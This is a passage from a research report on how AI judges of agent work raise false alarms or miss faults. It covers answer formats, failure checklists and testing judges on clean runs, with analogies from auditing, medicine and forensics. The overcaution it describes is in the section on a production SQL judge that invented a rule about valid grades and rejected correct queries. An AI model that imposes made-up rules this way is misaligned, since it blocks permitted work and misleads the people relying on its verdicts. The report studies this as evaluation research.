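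With the printed "none" option, ten of the eleven models also declined more answerable questions than they did in the pooled format. If answering counts as flagging, Gemini 3.6 Flash's hit rate fell from 85.6% to 73.0% and its false alarm rate from 27.8% to 12.0%. Its d′ rose only from 1.65 to 1.79, while c went from −0.24 to 0.28, so most of the change was a higher threshold for answering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's threshold rose too, but its d′ also improved, from 1.17 to 1.68. The formats differ in pooling as well as in the "none" option, so the option may not be responsible for the whole shift. The models also did little or no reasoning before answering, and they might use a "none" option differently if they worked through each question first.

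Training can produce the same trade-off. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with and without a correct "None of the above". With one training method, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was one of the wrong options. Its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

### When an extra option draws answers away

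Models declined too rarely in the removed-answer experiments, but they declined too often in another experiment. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic puzzles in which a conclusion was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, choosing "Unknown" 69.4% of the time on one of the two sets of puzzles, where its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

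The wording of the extra option made little difference. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had much the same effect as "Unknown", and so did the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". In one case, a model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the abstention, regardless of what the word means.

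The researchers also argue that the models could have answered many of the puzzles they declined. Once the researchers removed the extra option, the models got about 66% of those puzzles right, where guessing would give 50%. But this also suggests that much of the uncertainty was real. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the puzzles and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 66% would then mean, roughly, that the models knew the answer to a third of the puzzles and guessed on the other two-thirds.

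"Unknown" is also a sensible answer to puzzles of this type, and it is the correct answer to some puzzles in both collections, though the main experiment left those out. A model that sees a third answer next to "true" and "false" could reasonably take it to mean "neither follows", whatever the word is. The results with random words therefore don't show that the models ignored the meaning of the choice.

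Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect, and models chose it at most 7.4% of the time on any set. The logic puzzles still showed an effect when put into a lettered format, so the labels don't explain the difference. It could come from the number of options or the type of problem.

A judge that returns "faulty" or "correct" faces a choice more like the true-or-false puzzles than the four-option questions, so adding "unclear" might replace many verdicts, including correct reports of real faults. Unlike "no fault", "unclear" also leaves the item without a verdict. For example, Claude's 26 "Unclear" answers in Beesetty's rerun were left out of the comparison with the reviewers. A developer who counts such answers as passes will get fewer false alarms and probably more misses. Counting them as flags will have the opposite effect.

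### How far the exam results apply to judges

These experiments used exam questions and logic puzzles, which differ from fault reports. An exam question normally has a correct option, and models have seen many examples in which one of the listed answers is right. A checklist doesn't imply that one of its faults is present, since most of the work a judge sees may contain none of them. Removing the correct answer also makes an exam question unusual, while a customer service record with no faults is ordinary. Judges might therefore accept "none" more readily than these models did. They might also accept it less readily, because deciding that a long record contains no fault means ruling out every type on the list at every step.

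No published experiment appears to vary only the "none" option in a judge's prompt. The prompt test by Park and colleagues comes fairly close, but it changed what the judge was told to look for, not how it could pass an item.

A direct test would give one judge the same clean and faulty records in four formats. The first would require a failure type, the second would add "none" to the printed list, the third would say only in the instructions that the judge may report no fault, and the fourth would ask for a verdict before any failure type. The definitions and order of the failure types would have to stay the same. If printing "none" only raises the judge's threshold for reporting a fault, false alarms and hits should both fall. If the required field was making the judge report faults it had already ruled out, false alarms should fall much further than hits.

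### A long list that led to too few reports

A long failure checklist does not always lead a judge to report too many faults. In *Why, Where, How*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a method for correcting database queries that AI models wrote from plain-language questions. In developing it, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to diagnose 549 faulty queries. The prompt contained the question, the query, the database structure and short definitions of 31 error types. They asked the model to decide whether the query was correct and to list errors.

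Claude found no error in about 91 of the queries (16.6%). Across the full set, it reported 726 errors, while the benchmark listed 1,160. It reported too few errors for 58.7% of the queries and too many for 6.2%. Even for queries with only one error, its diagnosis was exactly right 52.7% of the time.

A judge that decides separately whether work is correct can therefore read a list of 31 error types and still pass the work. Lee and colleagues didn't test the same list without the separate decision, so we don't know whether that decision caused the under-reporting. Claude may also have missed errors because it saw neither a correct query nor its result. And the researchers discarded any error label they couldn't match to the 31 types, which could have removed some valid reports.

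All 549 queries in the test were faulty, so the test could not measure false alarms on correct queries. Claude flagged 83.4% of the faulty queries, and its score would be the same whether it would flag 5% of correct queries or 50%. At 5%, its d′ would be about 2.6 and its c about 0.3, which would make it a cautious judge with good discrimination. At 50%, its d′ would be about 1.0 and its c about −0.5.

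### Tests in which every run has failed

Many test sets for judges of AI agents contain only failed runs. According to *CatchBench* (2026), which surveys such tests, Who&When Pro has 12,326 runs with a deliberately added error, and AgentErrorBench has 200 failed runs annotated by experts. These sets test whether a judge can locate or classify a failure, but not whether it would wrongly report one in a successful run. A response format that requires the judge to report a fault therefore doesn't lower its score on them.

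In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two sets from AgentRx, with 44 and 29 failed runs. They counted a failure as detected if the judge returned at least one suspected step. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected all 44 failures in the first set. A judge that named step 1 of every run would also have detected all 44. Phan and colleagues state that the measure captures only recall.

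Their second measure, for location, is the share of known failures in the detected runs that lie within one or three steps of a step the judge named. As defined, it has no penalty for naming extra steps, so a judge that listed every step would score 100% on this measure too.

Locating faults accurately doesn't prevent false alarms either. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier to score each step of a run separately and pick the highest-scoring one. It found the faulty step in all 311 failed runs from one agent system. But some step always has the highest score, so the same rule would also name a step in every successful run, a false alarm rate of 100%.

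Failed runs can reveal some false alarms because parts of them contain no faults. In Aegis, a test in which judges name the agents at fault in a multi-agent conversation, a judge raises a false alarm when it blames an agent that made no error. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exactly the right agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 20.7% |
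| Blame every agent | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |

The F1 scores are nearly identical because the rule's higher recall makes up for its false accusations. Precision and the share of exact answers show the difference. The rule's recall is below 100% because some names in the answer key don't match the names in the conversations. After the researchers corrected differences in capitalization and spacing, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on F1 and 19.5 points on exact answers.

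In AFTraj, another test, the judge sees a run one turn at a time and decides after each turn whether anything has gone wrong yet. Until the first error, the right answer is "no", so an early alarm counts as a mistake. GPT-4.1 identified the right turn with its first alarm in 82 of 163 failed runs. This format gives the judge repeated chances to report no fault. But all 163 runs eventually go wrong, so the test would need runs known to be clean to show whether the judge would stay silent to the end.

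## Checklists and expectation in human auditing

People also check work against lists of possible faults, and psychologists were studying how expectations affect people long before AI judges existed. Orne became interested in the subject after noticing how much people would do for an experimenter. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour wanted to know why, while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment only asked where to do them. People given 2,000 sheets of sums, clearly more than anyone could finish, kept adding until the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group. Orne concluded that participants want to be "good subjects" who help the experiment succeed, so they act on any hints they notice about its hypothesis.

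Orne and a colleague then ran a more formal test. Other researchers had reported that people deprived of sight and sound performed worse on tasks. Orne's participants signed a release form and had a red panic button, as in such an experiment, but spent the four hours in a well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. Ten control participants had no panic button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at a lenient 10% level. Some of the difference may have come from the controls, since telling people they are controls implies that nothing should happen to them.

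Orne also suspected that subtle cues work best. People who see plainly what the experimenter wants may lean the other way, trying to be honest. A failure checklist is a very obvious cue, so the theory of demand characteristics doesn't settle whether a list will make people more or less suspicious.

### Red-flag checklists in fraud audits

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and many use checklists of "red flags", or warning signs of fraud. A red flag, such as pay that depends on ambitious sales targets, is not itself a fault. The auditor ticks yes or no for each sign and then judges how likely fraud is.

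In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Pincus (1989) had senior auditors assess a case with or without fraud, some of them using a questionnaire. According to Wood's summary in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire did not significantly change risk ratings in the case without fraud but lowered them in the case with fraud, which made the two cases harder to tell apart.

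Hayes (2006), reviewing the experiment in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision to Use...*, reports that the auditors with the questionnaire gathered data more fully and consistently than those without it. Pincus suggested that auditors without the questionnaire may have concentrated on the bad signs, while the questionnaire led the others to weigh good, neutral and bad signs together.

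Asare and Wright (2004) found a similar drop in suspicion in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*. They gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from US Securities and Exchange Commission files. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors who received a standard programme of audit tests also designed less effective tests for fraud than those who received none. The experiment included no honest company for comparison, so the checklist may have made auditors worse at recognising fraud or less suspicious of all companies.

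Wood's own experiment is a better test of both possibilities. 140 senior auditors from four large firms, with just over three years' experience on average, read about a fictional textbook publisher and rated its fraud risk from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. Half the auditors in each version also read irrelevant facts, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. The checklist had 19 red flags.

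| Version of the case | Facts shown | Average rating without checklist | Average rating with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Relevant only | 5.61 | 5.58 |
| Low risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 5.37 | 4.82 |
| High risk | Relevant only | 6.07 | 7.00 |
| High risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.60 | 6.50 |

Wood studied dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken a judgment. These facts lowered ratings by an average of 0.63 points among auditors with a checklist and raised them by 0.15 among those without one. Wood's explanation is that the checklist describes a typical fraudulent company, so auditors treat anything that doesn't match it as a sign of honesty. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference between the groups is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Much of the difference also comes from auditors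 without a checklist, who rated the high-risk company higher after reading the irrelevant facts.

The table also weakly suggests that the checklist helped participants distinguish the high-risk company from the low-risk one. Averaged over both sets of facts, the high-risk company scored about 1.5 points above the low-risk one with the checklist and about 0.8 points above it without. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two gaps roughly one time in nine. The checklist raised scores most, from 6.07 to 7.00, when the case contained warning signs that were on the list and no irrelevant facts. It did not raise suspicion in either low-risk group.

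Other experiments with audit checklists have had mixed results. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared unaided auditors with auditors who used a checklist, a statistical model or an expert system, a program designed to involve the user more in the assessment. Expert system users were best at distinguishing levels of fraud risk, followed by statistical model users, who did better than both the checklist users and the unaided auditors. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) argue in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* that many of the poor results concern generic lists whose answers the auditor had to combine by judgment. They expect better results from lists that fit the client and have a formal rule for combining the answers.

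A checklist can also make auditors more lenient about things it doesn't cover. For *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013) asked 55 experienced auditors in the Netherlands to judge accounting methods that were aggressive but broke no explicit rule. Half had to complete a checklist confirming that the company had disclosed everything required, which doesn't establish whether its methods are appropriate. These auditors found the methods more acceptable than the others did, especially if the company's management had hired them. The researchers suggest that ticking boxes discourages critical thought. An AI judge that has just passed a record on every listed item might likewise overlook an unlisted fault, though this experiment can't show that it would.

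Some researchers also worry that lists narrow attention. Zimbelman, who studies fraud auditing, told BYU News that fraud checklists tend to make auditors focus too heavily on executives' attitudes and character. One remedy is to have auditors assess attitudes, incentives and opportunities separately. Favere-Marchesi (2013) tested this with 60 audit managers. When executives' attitudes looked reassuring, managers who made separate assessments responded more to changes in incentives and opportunities than those who only sorted the warning signs into categories. But separate assessments don't always help. Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) found that auditors who rated a fraud's likelihood and size separately were less concerned about high-risk schemes than those who made one overall rating.

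### Expecting fraud and looking for confirmation

An audit rule can raise suspicion without a checklist. Hayes describes an experiment in which Zimbelman (1997) required some auditors to rate the risk of fraud separately from the overall risk of the audit. These auditors spent longer reading the warning signs and budgeted more hours than other auditors for both the case with fraud and the case without it. They became more careful but no better at directing their effort to the case with fraud. The extra hours are not false alarms, though, because an auditor who works them may well conclude that the company is honest.

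Expectations can also lower suspicion. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical than a control group given no information about the risk. Overall, auditors led to expect a moderate or high risk were more sceptical than the control group, but expecting a high risk made no difference among senior auditors.

Once auditors have an expectation, they may give too much weight to evidence that fits it. Bamber, Ramsay and Tubbs, in *An examination of the descriptive validity of the belief-adjustment model*, found that auditors at two levels of experience responded more strongly to evidence that confirmed their initial hypothesis, whether or not the case involved irregularities. Confirmation bias makes auditors miss fraud if they start by believing the accounts are sound, and would produce false alarms only if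 they started by suspecting fraud.

Auditors don't always look for confirmation, however. When a company considers correcting accounts that its auditors have already approved, the audit firm sends a team to review the evidence. The University of Notre Dame's *To Restate or Not Restate* reports that these teams searched for evidence against the original opinion, especially when the stakes were very high. Ricchiute, an accounting researcher, had expected them to defend it.

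The most encouraging result comes from *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017), an experiment that named a single warning sign. The 31 auditors who took part had an average of 24 years' experience. Each read four excerpts of chief executives answering analysts' questions and judged whether the results under discussion were fraudulent. The excerpts came from five companies later linked to fraud and five others, and the auditors knew that half the companies were fraudulent. Some also learned that people who deceive often feel discomfort, which may show in what they say.

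Without this cue, the auditors did no better than chance on the fraudulent companies. With it, their accuracy on those companies rose above 50%, and they were better at picking out the sentences related to the fraud. Their accuracy on the honest companies was above 50% with and without the cue, so the cue did not make them call every company fraudulent, though it could still have caused a smaller rise in false alarms.

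The cue seems to help only experienced auditors. *Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* (2017), a news report on the study, quotes Peecher, one of the researchers, as saying that audit students given the same prompt performed no better than chance. Peecher added that bright new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and learn over time to raise fewer false alarms. Hobson and colleagues think that experienced auditors become too reluctant to suspect fraud. Raising a suspicion means extra work, tension with the client and often a worse performance review, so auditors learn to explain warning signs away. The cue may have worked by lowering a threshold for suspicion that was too high. If so, a judge whose threshold is already low would gain less from it.

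### Symptom checklists in medicine

Medical researchers have compared lists with open questions more directly, because they need to know which side effects a drug causes. In *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events*, Bent, Padula and Avins (2006) studied 214 men with enlarged prostates who had all taken a placebo for a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer one of two open questions about medical problems or to go through a list of common side effects. Of the men given the list, 77% reported at least one problem, compared with 13% to 14% of those asked an open question.

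In *Adverse Nondrug Reactions*, Reidenberg and Lowenthal (1968) gave a symptom list to 414 healthy people who were taking no medicine. Only 19% reported having none of the symptoms in the previous three days. None of the reported symptoms could have been an effect of a drug, but many were probably real. Most people occasionally have a headache or feel tired, and may forget it or think it not worth mentioning unless someone asks. More reports can therefore mean better recall, a lower threshold for calling something a symptom, or both.

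A placebo group helps researchers interpret such reports. If 30% of patients on the drug and 25% of those on the placebo tick "headache", the drug probably accounts for about five percentage points, provided that patients were randomly assigned to the two groups. The 25% includes both ordinary headaches and headaches that people notice or report because they expect them. To separate the two, researchers also need to vary what patients expect. Mondaini and colleagues (2007) did this with finasteride, a prostate drug, by telling only some of the men taking it about possible sexual side effects. About 44% of the men who were told reported such effects, compared with 15% of the others. However, some of the men who weren't told may have had problems that they didn't connect to the drug or didn't mention.

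These results look very different from those in auditing, perhaps partly because people use the answers differently. Each "yes" on a symptom list counts as a report, whereas auditors combine the answers on a red-flag list into one overall rating, and many "no" answers can reassure them. Most failure checklists for AI judges work like the symptom list, because a single "yes" is enough to flag the record.

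### Naming some possibilities and leaving out others

A list can also change how likely people think something is before they look at any evidence. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how someone describes it. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A compared with an alternative B is

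P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If someone splits A into named parts A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts of A reminds people of possibilities they overlook when they consider A as a whole. Suppose a reviewer of the kettle record gives "something went wrong" a support of 2 and "nothing went wrong" a support of 8. The judged probability of a fault is 2/10, or 20%. If naming six faults raises their combined support to 4 while "nothing went wrong" stays at 8, the probability rises to 4/12, or 33%, although the record is the same.

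In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. Other students estimated the shares due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and these added up to 73%. *Probability Judgement in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the same pattern among doctors at Stanford, who were given a description of a woman with abdominal pain. When two diagnoses were listed, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. When three more were listed, those three and "none of the above" together received 69%.

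Splitting a possibility into examples doesn't always make it seem likelier. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming unusual examples could lower the judged probability of the whole. People asked about death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease may think mainly of the rarer illnesses named. A checklist of far-fetched faults might reduce suspicion in the same way, which would fit some of the results on red flags.

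In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge causes that a list omits. People saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. One group saw the full diagram and attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

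Part of this effect may come from how people sort the causes. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, showed that people may move an omitted cause into a related remaining branch. Someone who doesn't see an ignition branch might count an ignition fault as a battery problem. That person remembers the cause but mislabels it, much as an AI judge may give a real failure the nearest label on its list.

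### Case context and the origin of blind examination

Forensic examiners face a stronger kind of expectation when they know what the police believe. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that each had declared a match about five years earlier. The experts, who didn't recognise the prints, were told that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide and one still called them a match.

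This was a very small study, and the story the experts heard was unusually suggestive. In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) used more ordinary context, such as a suspect's confession, with six experts who each re-examined eight pairs of prints. The experts changed four of 24 decisions with misleading context and two of 24 with none. The difference is too small to show that the context mattered, but the changes made without context show that experts sometimes disagree with themselves. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found that experts given biasing context reached fewer definite conclusions than a control group and made fewer errors. Novices were more likely to follow the context and get the answer wrong.

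The usual protection is to keep the context from the examiner. Blind examination goes back at least to 1784, when a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier investigated "animal magnetism", a supposed healing force. The commissioners blindfolded people and found that they felt the force when they believed someone was directing it at them, whether or not anyone was. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) adapted the principle for DNA analysis by having the analyst interpret the crime-scene sample and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Blind rubrics apply the same idea to AI judges.

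### When faults are rare

People are also more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people had grown used to answering "no" and were pressing the key too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) then found that the problem persisted in a harder luggage search, even when people could correct their mistakes. Rarity mainly raised people's threshold for reporting a tool and had little effect on their ability to tell bags with tools from bags without.

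Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. In their experiments, people lowered their threshold for identifying something as it became rarer, and so raised more false alarms. Participants in one experiment judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when threatening faces became rarer among the faces they judged, and when unethical proposals became rarer among research plans.

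Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. Wolfe's participants learned whether their answers were right, and Levari's did not. When Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran the dot task without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue became rarer. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue. An inspector who never learns which reports were wrong may therefore gradually start to report more minor things as faults.

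### Where the comparison with AI judges holds

Zimbelman's auditors closely resemble the models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, which flagged more vulnerable code and more harmless code when asked to find violations. Both groups scrutinized good and bad cases more closely when asked to consider wrongdoing. The symptom lists and the taxonomy in *JuICE* both produced many more reports, an unknown share of which were real. In both settings, answers to an open-ended question are a strict standard of comparison, because people and AI judges leave out things they could have reported.

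The comparison is weaker where the human result depends on memory. Dror and colleagues relied on a gap of about five years so that the experts would not recognise prints they had already examined. A tester can give an AI judge the same record with and without a checklist a minute apart, and if each call is separate, nothing carries over from the first. This allows a direct comparison on every item, which is rarely possible with people. Separate calls also prevent a run of clean records from changing the judge's threshold, as one did for Wolfe's and Levari's participants. The threshold could still drift if the judge reads many records in one conversation.

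Auditors and AI judges differ even more in their incentives. Hobson and colleagues note that auditors who report fraud at a client lose that client about half the time. Auditors therefore have strong reasons to avoid false alarms, which may be why red-flag lists did so little to raise suspicion of honest or low-risk companies. An AI judge has no client or career to lose, and it doesn't learn from a false alarm unless a developer retrains it or changes its instructions. The audit experiments are thus poor evidence either way on whether a failure checklist will make an AI judge raise false alarms on clean work, since the model's training may have made it cautious or quick to find fault for reasons that don't apply to auditors.

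## Testing a judge on work known to be clean

The direct way to learn how an AI judge treats clean work is to give it some. Many testers instead seed faults into good work and report only the share the judge flags. This hit rate can look respectable even when the judge is flagging work indiscriminately.

### Why a hit rate cannot show detection

For the simulated refund desk, Mohammadi scripted an agent that follows the shop's procedure exactly and used it to produce 100 clean runs. A program then made one change to a clean run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replayed the rest. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types. Because the program inserted the faults, nobody had to decide afterwards which runs were faulty.

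Four of the fault types, including the skipped eligibility check, leave the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply gets the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. Given only that text, the 14-billion-parameter (14B) version of Qwen 2.5 flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type. It flagged 74% of the runs with a skipped check, but it would have flagged them just as often without the fault.

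The hit rates differed between fault types because of where the program had placed the faults. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly referred an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order to a person. The judge seemed good at finding skipped checks because they occur only in runs that end in a refund, which it often flagged even when they were clean.

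To remove this effect, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

A value of 1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and none of the clean originals. A value of 0 means it flagged both at the same rate. The table gives results for three judges. The 8B judge is Llama 3.1.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
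|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0 of 100 | 0.83 |
| 14B, judging only the reply | 61% | 33 of 100 | 0.16 |
| 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100 of 100 | −0.01 |

The last column covers the 251 faulty runs whose clean original was among the 100. For the reply-only judge, subtracting 33% from 61% would give 0.28, well above the paired figure of 0.16. Many of the faults were in refund runs, which this judge tended to flag with or without a fault, so the subtraction overstates how well it detected faults.

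The 8B judge still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it had some information about the fault's location that its verdict didn't reflect.

Paired discrimination depends on the judge's threshold for flagging faults, whereas d′ ideally does not. A judge with a d′ of 2.49 scores 0.75 if it flags 5% of clean items, but only about 0.27 if its threshold is high enough that it flags 0.1%. Testers should therefore report the hit rate and false alarm rate alongside the paired discrimination score.

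### What the judge reads and what it is asked

All three judges used the same list of failure types, which included "none". One of them flagged no clean runs, so a list doesn't always cause false alarms. Mohammadi didn't test a prompt without the list, so the study can't show what effect the list had. It may have raised the other two judges' false alarm rates, lowered them or made no difference.

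The two 14B judges differed both in what they read and in what the prompt asked. Mohammadi later separated the effects of these two differences by testing all four combinations in one session, with the same model and output format. By then the set of clean runs had grown to 141, so that it included the original version of every faulty run.

| Judge reads | Judge's task | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
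|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The judge raised no false alarms under either task when it could see the steps, but it flagged 16% to 23% of clean runs when it saw only the reply. The difference between the two tasks could be chance. This happened even though the judge was told explicitly, in both reply-only prompts, that not seeing the steps is no evidence of a failure.

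The task made more difference to how many real faults the judge caught. When the judge could see every step but had to report only faults that showed in the reply, it caught all 100 refunds where the agent skipped the check or ignored its result. It caught only 6 of the 50 runs where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, also varied what a judge could read. Of the four inputs, stating the requirements an answer had to meet reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. A checklist may therefore do more harm when the judge lacks the information to rule out its items, though neither study tested this.

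### What zero false alarms in 100 runs can prove

A judge that flags none of 100 clean runs may still raise false alarms. If its true rate is F, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs is (1 − F)^100. The usual 95% interval extends to the value of F at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

F = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%

Suppose 5% of runs are faulty and the judge catches 85.7% of them, as the step-checking judge did. If it never raises a false alarm, its precision is 100%. At a false alarm rate of 3.6%, precision is

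(0.05 × 0.857) / (0.05 × 0.857 + 0.95 × 0.036) = 55%

So, given this result, anywhere from none to nearly half of the flags could be wrong. The table shows how much a larger clean set would narrow that range if the judge again flagged nothing in it.

| Clean runs, none flagged | Upper limit for the false alarm rate | Lowest precision if 5% of runs are faulty | Lowest precision if 0.1% are faulty |
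|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 55% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 86% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 92% | 19% |
| 3,700 | 0.1% | 98% | 46% |

These limits account for chance, but not for kinds of clean work missing from the set. Mohammadi's clean runs all came from one script and were much alike. When the 14B model drove the agent itself for 60 runs, a rule-based checker passed 47 of them, and the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. In each of the four, the agent had repeated a call. The checker has no rule against needless calls, so these may be real faults. A scripted agent would not have repeated the calls, so the scripted runs could not show how the judge treats them.

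### Correct tables that judges rejected

In the post *The false positive problem*, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) tested seven recent models on tables from FinePDFs, an open collection of documents. They don't explain in the post how they picked the tables. All three work for Reducto, which sells software that converts documents into structured data, so the company has an interest in showing that judges wrongly reject such conversions.

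The engineers' method needs no human labels. Reducto's software converted each table to HTML, the code behind web pages, and the engineers turned that HTML back into a picture. Each judge compared the picture with the HTML that had produced it. The two should match even if the software had misread the original document. The test used 538 matching pairs and 538 copies with one deliberate error each. The judges marked content, structure and formatting separately as correct or incorrect.

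Billa and colleagues found that the false alarm rate on the matching pairs varied considerably by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged fairly sparingly, but it also had trouble detecting the seeded errors.

One of the false alarms came from a typo in a picture of a table, which contained the words "Pre-Primany / Primany". The HTML reproduced them exactly, but five of the models read "Primany" in the picture as "Primary" and rejected the HTML for not matching.

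The clean labels are reliable but not quite certain. A picture can omit something that is in the HTML, for example if the font lacks a character, and a judge would then be right to report a fault. The engineers gave every judge the same three criteria, so the audit can't show whether a longer or shorter list would have changed the rates.

### A production judge that invented rules

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a judge that a company was already using. The company's system writes questions about a customer database and turns them into SQL database queries. The judge, GPT-4o mini, then decides whether each query does what the question asks. The audit began after analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting plausible queries for reasons that didn't hold up.

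Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of them chosen because the judge had flagged them. They found 192 to be correct, and the judge had flagged 148 of those, or 77.1%. The whole collection had 1,482 queries, so these 148 false alarms mean the judge flagged at least 10% of the correct ones. The 77.1% isn't its false alarm rate on ordinary work, since a sample made up entirely of flagged queries would have given 100%.

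The judge agreed with people much better on another sample of 200 queries, with a kappa of 0.42 instead of 0.04. Liu and colleagues describe this sample as uniformly random, but it contains exactly 140 queries that a newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had rated faithful, 20 it had rated slightly flawed and 40 it had rated unfaithful. That is 20% unfaithful, compared with 11.5% in the whole collection. The researchers probably drew a fixed number from each group, in which case this sample doesn't represent ordinary work either.

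About two-thirds of the 148 false alarms had the same cause. One database column holds grades from A to E, the code "z" and empty values, all of them valid. The judge saw some of these values in a preview of the query's results, assumed that only A to D were valid, although the question set no such rule, and rejected the query for "including invalid grades".

Removing the preview cut the share of correct queries flagged from 77% to 7%, but raised the share of faulty queries missed from 14% to 60%. By the formulas for d′ and c, discrimination improved from 0.33 to 1.22 while the threshold rose from −0.90 to 0.87. The improvement probably looks larger than it was, because most of the queries in the sample had been flagged under the original prompt, and almost any change to that prompt would have reduced the false alarms among them. The same applies to the newer judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen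 and GPT-5.4 mini, which flagged 1.6%, 3.7% and 4.7% of the correct queries respectively.

### Building a balanced clean set

A balanced clean set has roughly as many clean items as faulty ones, so a tester can use it to measure both how often a judge reports faults that are not there and how often it misses real ones. Matched pairs are a good way to build such a set. The tester copies a piece of work that someone has checked and changes one thing to introduce a fault, which keeps length, topic and difficulty the same. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the same comparison for judges that check whether documents are up to date.

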